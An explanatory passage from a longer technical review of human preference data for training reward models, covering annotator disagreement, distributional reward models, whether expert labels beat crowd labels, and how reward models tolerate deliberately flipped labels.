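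This calculation is only an illustration, because the self-agreement figures come from different people and tasks from the 73%. With 68%, the formula gives an impossible value of $S$ above 100%. To estimate $S$, a study would have to collect both figures on the same pairs. Even then, an annotator's settled preference could be mistaken.

The result also weakens the repeat checks from the previous section. The worked example there assumed that a careful annotator answers at random on 10% of repeated pairs. If all ten participants were careful, 68% consistency would mean that they answered at random on 64% of repeated pairs. An employer would then need many more repeats to tell careful annotators from lazy ones.

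### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues studied what annotators disagreed about, as well as how often. They call preferences diverging when annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

The definition excludes pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, but it includes some mild disputes, because one strong preference for the first answer and one slight preference for the second are enough to qualify. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are rarer. They made up 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of the 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%) that the researchers held back for testing.

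The researchers studied 100 contested pairs from each dataset to build a list of causes of disagreement. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
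| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern should limit the answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked at all | 5% | 4% |
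| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline or push back | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples have no right answer. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on style and other factors, and another wrote 53 words saying it depends on the person. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as robust and scalable, and the other printed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preference.

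The last row of the table counts contested pairs in which an answer contained an error, which doesn't directly measure how many labels were wrong. In one of these pairs, the user wants an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer offers Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Annotators without training in number theory have little chance of telling which is closer to correct, and those who spot the error may still disagree about how much it matters. Multiplying the share of pairs that were contested by the share of those with an error gives about 5 or 6% of all pairs in both datasets. The samples are small, though, and even with 100 pairs, a share of 14% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

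A more serious problem with the conclusion about individual preference is that the table has no row for annotators who were tired, confused or not reading. The researchers, rather than the annotators, assigned the causes. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length, because length is the visible difference between the answers. They also agreed only moderately on which causes applied to a pair (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Their work shows that contested pairs nearly always contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but it is weaker evidence that the annotators disagreed for that reason.

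### What reward models make of contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on such data, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label as a separate example.

In principle, the second way should preserve the disagreement. If three of four annotators prefer the first answer, the loss over their four labels is lowest when the model gives that answer a 75% chance of winning. If the model is trained on only the majority's label, the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. The researchers then took pairs the models had not seen and measured the average probability each model gave to whichever answer it scored higher.

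| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on all labels made the models less confident about all pairs, but did little to make them less confident about contested pairs in particular. On MultiPref, they were at least as confident about pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers as about pairs where annotators agreed. A policy trained against such a reward model gets about as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody prefers.

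Giving each answer a single score is part of the problem. The gap between two answers' scores should be zero both when everyone finds them equally good and when people are evenly split over which is better, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards. In their main version, the reward for an answer follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the difference between two answers follows

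$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right).$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to rate similar answers alike, and during training it rises with the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the share of annotators who chose it.

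Suppose two answers have equal means. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and hardly any will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% will call a tie, and 45% will strongly prefer one answer. An ordinary reward model would assign a gap of zero in both cases.

The researchers compared the models as detectors of contested pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random contested pair as more likely to be contested than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between scores as the sign of dispute.

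| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

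The best distributional model beats the ordinary ones by about 0.16 on each dataset, and the new method predicts annotators' choices as accurately as before. The earlier method did worse on both measures, probably because it learned only which answer won and ignored ties and the strength of preferences.

Still, 0.615 is a modest score. Given one pair that annotators disputed and one they agreed on, the detector identifies the disputed one about 62% of the time, so using it to clean a dataset would remove many agreed pairs and keep many disputed ones.

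A dataset with far more labels per pair supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Annotators often disagreed widely. The scores of six highly ranked reward models correlated less well with the average human preference on the most divisive pairs than on the full set. Some of that drop would occur with any scorer, because the average preference on a divided pair is close to zero, which leaves little variation to predict.

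### Mistake or difference?

The traditional view is that each item has one true label, which annotators report with varying reliability. The Dawid-Skene model estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, so it gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the inferred labels. This is surely the right approach for a question about a drug dose. The evidence that annotators contradict themselves supports applying it more widely, since nobody benefits from a model that has learned an annotator's slips. Xu and Jurgens also list fatigue, item order, and answers chosen to maximize pay as sources of disagreement, and none of these reflects a point of view worth preserving.

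Even if the disagreement is entirely a matter of taste, a company that trains one model for everybody and knows nothing about the person asking still has to choose a default. If 60% of users prefer the longer answer, giving it satisfies more people than giving the shorter one.

The argument for keeping disagreement is that majority voting always overrules the 40% who prefer short answers. Accidental errors average out, but a consistent preference does not. Xu and Jurgens cite research linking annotators' labels to their moral values, political attitudes and experience of a community. For instance, members of a community read gang-related language differently from academics, and outvoting them would remove knowledge that the academics lack. Demographic categories are a poor substitute for such knowledge, however. The survey reports that they do not consistently explain who disagrees on less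 socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

Majority voting also can't find an answer that was not among the options. If a prompt has two reasonable readings, the best reply may be to ask which one the user meant. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic evaluation penalizes such questions. They used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six other prompts, one of the models asked for clarification, and that model lost on five. A developer who trained a model to ask, or to refuse in doubtful cases, would see its measured performance fall even if many users approved.

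A trained policy can rarely give the answer a minority prefers even when every label is kept in the training data. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, that the reward model learns this split exactly, and that the reference policy produces both answers equally often. The gap in reward is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the formula for the best policy in the first section implies that the trained policy favors the popular answer by a factor of $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the 70/30 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy, it gives the popular answer almost 5,000 times as often as the other. To serve both groups, a developer has to change how the policy uses the information about preferences, for example by asking the user or learning individual preferences.

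Both views are right about some pairs. Disagreement over the generator of a group is best treated as error, and disagreement over the necklace as a difference between annotators. Xu and Jurgens write that measures such as kappa "conflate ambiguity with unreliability", so telling the two apart requires some knowledge of why annotators disagreed, which is expensive to get for thousands of pairs.

### Dropping the contested pairs

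A simpler solution is to leave out pairs on which annotators disagree. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and contained about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues later analyzed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cited its test of consistency and kept only pairs in which the participant judged one answer much better than the other, which left 291 of 673 clear choices. This filters by strength of preference rather than agreement, since each participant judged answers to their own queries and there was no second opinion to compare.

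Removing pairs on which annotators disagree makes the remaining labels more reliable on average. A label that four people independently agree on is less likely to be a mistake, and the developer no longer has to train the reward model to score one response much higher than the other when annotators were split.

Neither paper shows that filtering gives a better model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without the contested pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its method predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge, but both figures come from the pairs with strong preferences. They do not show how well either would predict the other choices, or whether also training on the slight preferences would have helped or hurt.

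The filter is also unreliable when there are few annotators. If the population splits 75 to 25 on a pair, four randomly chosen annotators will agree unanimously 32% of the time, so about a third of such pairs would pass as uncontested. If everyone has the same preference but each annotator mislabels the pair 10% of the time, the four labels will fail to match in 34% of cases, and the filter would discard those pairs even though people agree on them.

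Going by the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, a developer who removed every contested pair would lose 39% of the data, and the loss would not be random. It would include many of the examples about how to refuse, how far safety should limit an answer and what to do with an unclear request. The reward model would still score answers to such prompts by extrapolating from easier ones, but nobody would have decided which answers it should score higher. Removing contested pairs from a benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for general evaluations with a language model as judge, is easier to defend. It prevents the benchmark from penalizing a model for taking the less popular side, and developers can still test refusals and clarifying questions separately.

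Filtering by agreement also raises the proportion of pairs that every annotator got wrong. If all annotators mislabel the same 10 pairs out of 100 and disagree on 30 others, dropping those 30 raises that proportion from 10% to about 14%.

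## Do experts label differently from crowd workers, and do their labels train better models?

If every annotator in a group misses the same error, asking more people like them doesn't reveal it. A developer might therefore pay experts, on the assumption that they label differently from crowd workers, that their labels are more accurate, and that models trained on those labels turn out better. The labels do differ, though much of the difference could be the ordinary disagreement between any two people. One small experiment with planted errors supports the claim that expert labels are more accurate. The evidence that they train better models is only indirect, because the medical and legal projects described below changed much more than the annotators.

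The word "expert" also means different things in different studies. It can refer to a person with a master's degree in any subject, an employee trained in annotation, a practicing lawyer or a licensed physician.

### How often the labels differ

MultiPref allows a direct comparison because two ordinary crowd workers and two experts labeled each pair of answers. The experts held graduate degrees, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). The dataset's designers assumed that annotators within each group were interchangeable and left it to others to check. Jha (2026), an independent researcher, checked this assumption in the preprint *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time about whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two were tied.

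Each group has only two people, so half of the expert verdicts depend on a rule for resolving disagreements between the two experts. The groups name opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule. Jha avoids this problem by using only the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

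These figures alone don't show an effect of expertise, because they lack a baseline for how often two pairs of crowd workers would name opposite winners. A calculation that is not in the preprint suggests that this could happen just as often. It assumes that expertise makes no difference and that each annotator independently has a 65% chance of picking the better answer, a 19% chance of calling a tie and a 16% chance of picking the worse answer. When both groups are unanimous, they will give different verdicts on 23% of pairs of answers and name opposite winners on 9.2%. The three probabilities were picked to match those two results, but they also predict that two experts will disagree 52% of the time, which is close to the measured 50.1%.

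MultiPref's figures are therefore consistent with the four annotators being interchangeable. Expertise could still matter on technical prompts, because an average over all prompts could hide the difference. One could test whether expertise causes the conflict between labels by regrouping them so that each group contains one expert and one crowd worker. If the regrouped labels conflict just as often, expertise is not the cause. A breakdown by subject would also help, because a degree should matter more for a question about contract law than for a poem.

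The MT-Bench votes give another reason for caution. Jha compared the votes of the benchmark's authors with those of the experts they recruited, again using only items on which each group was unanimous. The two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, almost the same rate as in MultiPref, even though neither group consisted of crowd workers.

Better evidence of a systematic difference comes from three language models that Jha used as judges of MultiPref's answers. If the two groups' labels were interchangeable, a judge should agree with both equally often. All three agreed more with the crowd workers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. These figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. With all pairs included, the gaps shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the gap is no larger than the margin of error.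 A judge would also agree more with the crowd workers if their labels were more consistent than the experts', even if it did not share their preferences. One explanation that Jha offers but could not test is that open models favor crowd workers' choices because developers mostly train them on crowd workers' preferences.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Baichuan, compares two groups' labels on 209 pairs of answers to prompts on general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group consisted of highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the other of people the company had hired from the general public. The groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and opposite labels on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie. The paper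 calls the employees experts, but annotation training doesn't show that they knew mathematics. It also doesn't report how often members of the same group agreed with each other, so this comparison has no baseline either.

Whatever their cause, these differences may matter little when labels are averaged. In MultiPref, the six models rank in the same order whether experts or crowd workers label the data, and no model's win rate differs by more than 2.8 points. Jha warns against relying on this, because with ten models spread over the same range, at least two would probably change places. Jha also warns that training uses labels one at a time and so should inherit the disagreement in full. That seems too strong, because a reward model's loss is also an average over thousands of pairs. Random differences between the groups should largely cancel, while a systematic difference would remain.

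### Whether experts catch more errors

When two groups disagree, the labels alone don't show which group is right. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, addressed this by using answers with deliberate errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways each. Some answers were correct, while others contained minor factual errors, major factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar, and each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers then checked the answers by hand and corrected those that did not follow the instructions.

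Showing every possible pair of answers in both orders made 5,280 comparisons. Together, 377 American crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged all of them, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200. Experts needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

Wu and Aji summarized the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system from chess. An answer type with rating $R_A$ should score

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

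against one with rating $R_B$, counting a tie as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale, on which one unit of score equals about 174 Elo points.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers, 100 words | Crowd workers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
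| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |

For two answers of about 100 words, one correct and one with several major errors, these ratings give the correct answer an expected score of 59% with crowd workers and 83% with experts. Crowd workers could prefer the wrong answer if it were longer, since a short correct answer would have an expected score of only 42% with them against a long answer with several major errors. With experts, the short correct answer would score 69%.

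The crowd workers may have noticed the errors but cared more about detail. To check, Wu and Aji ran a second round with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy, the crowd workers gave short answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 955 and short correct ones 963, which implies an expected score of 51% for the correct answer. The experts identified factual errors, but not all of them.

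This is the most direct evidence that experts label more accurately, because the errors were put there deliberately. But the expert sample is small. Each type of answer appeared in an average of about 33 of the 200 comparisons, so its rating is uncertain by up to about 60 points. The experts' 270-point gap between long correct answers and long answers with major errors is too large to be due to chance, but the 137-point gap between short correct answers and long bad ones could partly be.

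The other weakness is that the experiment didn't test specialized knowledge, because Wu and Aji deliberately left out mathematics, coding and other questions that demand it. One of the major errors in their test answers is the advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. Spotting that takes no expertise, so the crowd workers who missed such errors were probably reading carelessly. They did so even though they needed a success rate of at least 99% on more than 5,000 earlier tasks and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The experiment therefore shows that educated and probably more attentive people did better than ordinary crowd workers. It doesn't measure what a doctor adds on a medical question, where the advantage could well be larger.

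Yan and colleagues also compared both groups' labels with GPT-4's to try to find out which group was right. A product team picked 85 examples, focusing on cases where the employees and the outside annotators had disagreed. GPT-4's labels matched the employees' on 64% of them and the outside annotators' on 44%. This favors the employees, but GPT-4's labels don't establish which answers were better, since they may only reflect preferences similar to the employees'.

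The result is further limited because the team selected disagreements, which produced a set of difficult or ambiguous pairs. The 64% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-4 and the employees would agree on ordinary pairs. The main text nevertheless compares it with the 70% agreement between the two human groups on the original 209 pairs, and concludes that AI annotators are less consistent with experts than human annotators are. Supporting that conclusion would require GPT-4 to label the same 209 pairs as the outsiders.

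### How far experts agree with one another

An expert's label is a good standard only if another expert would usually give the same label. Agreement among experts varies widely, and much of the variation seems to come from differences in what they are asked to judge.

| Source | Who judged | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, on MultiPref | Two experts with graduate degrees | Which answer is better, ties allowed | 49.9% |
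| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | Which legal document is better | 66.2% with the majority of the others |
| Huang and colleagues | Annotators checking legal answers | Which answer is better, after selection for clear differences | 79.2% with ties, 83.9% without |
| Geng and colleagues | Licensed physicians | Whether an answer meets written criteria | Weighted kappa 0.88 |

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers judge the kind of work that large law firms do, such as redrafting an indemnification clause or summarizing a deposition. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The levels differed in qualities such as depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons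 and preferred the higher-level document 66.9% of the time.

The 66.2% in the table measures how often individual lawyers agreed with a majority about levels of quality, rather than about particular texts. The researchers had generated 50 versions of each document, so two lawyers who compared "excellent" with "good" on the same task had usually read different texts, and some of their disagreement may reflect differences between those texts. Comparing each lawyer with a majority also gives a higher figure than comparing two individuals. For example, if every lawyer independently preferred the higher level two times out of three, the majority would nearly always favor the higher level. A single lawyer would then match the majority about two times out of three, but two lawyers picked at random would agree only 56% of the time.

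The lawyers were not necessarily wrong on a third of the comparisons. A document's level reflects only the quality the researchers requested, and GPT-5.4, used as a check, chose "excellent" over "good" documents in just 69 of 100 cases. The better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues had returning lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the researchers had reversed which document was longer. If being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length, and without it they would have picked the higher level only about 56% of the time. Length and quality may be hard to separate in law, where a thorough answer covers more exceptions, but even experienced lawyers may have used length as a shortcut.

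*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement, 79%, on Chinese legal questions. The team first scored answers automatically and kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. An annotator then checked each pair against a written rubric, and the team discarded pairs where the annotator's preference differed from the automatic one. The agreement rate comes from a second check on 5% of the remaining pairs, or about 67. It is not very high, given that two rounds of filtering had already removed doubtful cases.

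The physicians in *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to unanimity. They checked answers to 795 medical prompts against lists of specific criteria. Two doctors may disagree about which of two long answers is better overall but easily agree on whether each one mentions a dangerous drug interaction. However, high agreement on the items doesn't show that the list contains everything that matters. In Yang and colleagues' study, the lawyers' scores on expert-written rubrics favored the higher-quality document only 54% of the time, compared with 67% when they chose between documents directly.

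The same difference in format makes two well-known expert benchmarks harder to compare. HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, while GDPval has professionals compare pieces of work from their own fields. Agreement among HealthBench's physicians would therefore measure something different from agreement among GDPval's professionals, even if the two groups were equally skilled.

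### Nobody is an expert in everything

A company that hires doctors and lawyers still has to send each question to the right person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, describe this formally by letting an annotator's reliability depend on the question. For two options with true scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, annotator $i$ prefers the first with probability

$$P_i(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(s_1-s_2)\big).$$

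$\beta_i$ measures the annotator's reliability and can change with every comparison. It is unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in RLHF. When $\beta_i$ is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and when it is 0, the annotator chooses at random. A doctor might have a $\beta_i$ of 1 on drug doses and 0.1 on tax law. If the better answer scores 3 points higher, she picks it 95% of the time on drug doses and 57% of the time on tax law. Standard training treats her labels on both topics as equally informative.

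Daniels-Koch and Freedman used four simulated annotators, each reliable in a different region of the problem, to test how annotator expertise affects training. They trained a simulated body, not a language model, to either balance a pole on a cart or walk on two legs. When a randomly chosen annotator answered each question, the walker earned an average reward of 259 over five training runs. When the most reliable annotator for that question answered, it earned 890. On the pole task the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain a good part of the gain.

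In the simulation, the learner can look up exactly how reliable each annotator is on each question. No employer has this information, so in practice a company would have to estimate it from people's degrees or past labels. The InstructGPT labelers and the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study could skip items they lacked the expertise for, but this relies on people knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

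Some comparisons fall outside any single annotator's field. For example, two answers might address whether a hospital may reveal a patient's diagnosis. If one misdescribes the disease and the other misstates the law, neither a doctor nor a lawyer can reliably say which is worse. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such cases by choosing pairs of similar options, since each pair should then fall within one annotator's field. This made little difference to the walker and lowered the average reward on the pole task, possibly because comparing similar options is less informative.

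Their model also understates the harm from annotators who don't know the subject. In the simulation $\beta_i$ is never negative, so these annotators are at worst random, and random errors average out over many labels. But when Wu and Aji planted errors in answers, crowd workers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones more often than not. If accuracy is the criterion, their $\beta_i$ on those pairs was negative, and more labels of the same kind would only strengthen a reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

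### Training on expert labels

A fair test of expert labels would follow the same plan as the screening test described earlier, changing only who labels the pairs. MultiPref already has labels from two experts and two crowd workers on each pair, so one reward model could be trained on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers' labels. A third, trained on one label from each group, would help show how much of any difference comes from chance. As with screening, the test would need a standard that favors neither group, such as answers with planted errors.

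None of the studies in this section compared models trained on expert labels with models trained on crowd labels while keeping everything else the same. Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models but tested only judges. The medical and legal projects of 2026 train models with help from experts, but they change so much else that the annotators' contribution is impossible to isolate.

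*ProMedical* is the most detailed medical example. Geng and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 medical preferences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote criteria for each prompt, and medical professionals corrected batches of 500, which then served as examples for the next round. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against the criteria and agreed with human experts 93.2% of the time. The team also gave its reward model a separate judgment for each criterion and made any safety violation outweigh all other merits. Physicians did not label the whole dataset, and expert knowledge entered mainly through the criteria. The team did not train a comparison model on crowd workers' labels.

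According to the abstract, training a policy with this method raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. However, almost exactly these differences appear in the paper's results for judging other models' answers, where the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 64.3% overall and 65.6% on safety, and the trained reward model scored 86.6% and 87.4%. The gains may therefore reflect a better judge rather than a better medical assistant. The benchmark and the training data also used the same procedure for writing criteria, which favors a model trained on such criteria. The team does report that on HealthBench, an outside test, its policy also beat policies trained with other reward signals.

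A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing only the labels. Geng and colleagues relabeled an existing medical dataset according to different sets of criteria and trained Qwen3-8B on each version. In the simplest setting, the model scored 80.5% with the dataset's own labels, 81.9% with labels based on the new criteria and 79.0% with labels based on one of the rival methods. Because the versions differed in their criteria, the experiment doesn't show whether a doctor's label is more useful than a layperson's.

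Huang and colleagues found that training reward models for legal evaluation brought only limited and inconsistent gains. Their results also suggest that expertise doesn't always have to come from the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7% when they showed it a reference answer along with the two candidates. Crowd workers might benefit in the same way from a reference answer, which an expert would need to write only once, though the researchers tested this only on language models.

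*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal and tax information. The team raised the open model Qwen3.5-397B's average score from 73.3% to 78.4% on legal tests and from 81.9% to 85.1% on tax tests. They collected data from subject-matter experts for areas where existing training data was thin. They also rewrote and filtered large amounts of text, optimized the mix of data, designed new rewards and trained the model to use research tools. The average on general tests, which include mathematics and writing, also rose, from 73.5% to 76.7%. Legal and tax experts are unlikely to account for all of that gain, so some of the improvement in their own fields probably came from the other changes too.

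These projects show that developers can build good specialized systems with experts' help, but not whether the same number of labels from careful laypeople would have worked as well. Expert labels probably make a difference on questions where a layperson can't recognize the correct answer. It is still unclear how large the benefit is and whether it would remain in a dataset where such questions are rare.

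### Where expertise should matter least

Expertise helps least on questions of taste, such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, or whether a reader should get one paragraph or five. Zhang and colleagues traced most contested pairs in general-purpose data to matters of this kind, such as length and format. On these pairs, replacing crowd workers with experts only changes whose taste the labels reflect.

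Experts' preferences may be less suitable for training than crowd workers'. When Wu and Aji asked about helpfulness alone, the ratings implied that a long correct answer would score 79% against a short correct one among experts, and 59% among crowd workers. People with master's degrees may like detail more than the public does. If so, a chatbot trained on their labels would write longer answers for everyone without being more accurate.

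Many prompts combine a question of fact with a question of taste. Wu and Aji give the example of a detailed, complicated explanation of black holes for an eight-year-old, which may be accurate but useless to the child. A physicist can confirm the accuracy, but a primary school teacher can probably better judge whether the child will understand it.

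## How many flipped labels can a reward model tolerate?

None of the expert projects changed only the labels, but researchers can easily do so by deliberately adding errors. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of the training pairs in an existing preference dataset, then train a reward model on the result. They leave the test pairs alone and measure accuracy, the share of those pairs on which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random swapping as a standard protocol. In that paper, the researchers swapped an exact share of the pairs, whereas Shen and colleagues gave every pair the same chance of a swap, but in a large dataset both methods swap nearly the same share.

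In most of these experiments, accuracy falls surprisingly little until about a third of the labels are flipped. This has a mathematical explanation, but the usual way of reporting the results also makes reward models look more robust than they are.

### Thirty percent flips on four datasets

Shen and colleagues used four public datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue data from 2022, UltraFeedback contains answers and ratings that language models produced, LMSYS contains votes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and SafeRLHF is about safety. The reward models started from open language models that are now old and have 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, as a share of that model's best accuracy on the same dataset.

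| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are wrong, and call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". They saw the same pattern on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, where scores for ordinary chat and safety held up until 40% of the labels were flipped. On its harder chat questions and its reasoning questions, most of the models were too weak even without flipped labels for the flips to show a clear effect.

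The plain 7-billion-parameter model kept a smaller share of its peak accuracy than the two smaller models on every dataset. This doesn't prove that large models are more fragile, because a larger model usually has a higher peak and may still be the most accurate after the flips. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF than the plain one (92.7% against 78.9%), but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset with unflipped labels, some of which it may have memorized.

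### What a share of the peak leaves out

A reward model that guesses at random gets half of all pairs right. If the peak accuracy is 70%, a coin toss therefore keeps 71% of the peak, and 78.9% is not far above that. A better measure is how much of the gain over chance remains. For a peak accuracy $P$ and a retained share $s$, this is

$$\frac{sP - 0.5}{P - 0.5}.$$

Shen and colleagues show absolute accuracies only in charts, so the table below assumes three plausible peak accuracies. Each cell gives the accuracy after the flips and, in brackets, the share of the gain over chance that remains.

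| Share of peak kept | Peak of 65% | Peak of 70% | Peak of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% (lowest reported) | 51.3% (9%) | 55.2% (26%) | 63.1% (44%) |
| 90% | 58.5% (57%) | 63.0% (65%) | 72.0% (73%) |
| 95.4% (highest reported) | 62.0% (80%) | 66.8% (84%) | 76.3% (88%) |

In the best results, the reward model still looks fairly robust, keeping more than four fifths of what it learned with nearly a third of its labels flipped. In the worst, the Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF probably lost more than half of what it had learned, and with a peak of 65% it would have lost nearly everything. Even the results in the middle of the range show too much loss to be called "unaffected".

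*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports actual accuracies for a similar experiment, which used DPO to train Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF. The accuracy of the policy's implicit reward was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.3% with 10% random flips, 62.9% with 20%, 58.5% with 30% and 57.0% with 40%. At 30%, the model kept 92% of its peak accuracy but only 64% of its gain over chance. The small rise between 10% and 20% is most likely random variation in training, so differences of about half a point between such runs mean little.

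### Why the ranking survives

Suppose that annotators choose the better answer in a pair with probability $q$, and that experimenters then flip each label with probability $p$. A label favors the better answer if the annotator chose it and nobody flipped the label, or if the annotator chose the other answer and somebody did:

$$q' = q(1-p) + (1-q)p = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

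The second form shows that flipping moves every probability towards one half but never past it, as long as $p$ is below 50%. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, the new probability is 0.66. Most labels for such pairs still favour the better answer, so a reward model with unlimited data would learn to score that answer higher. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so this model would lose no accuracy.

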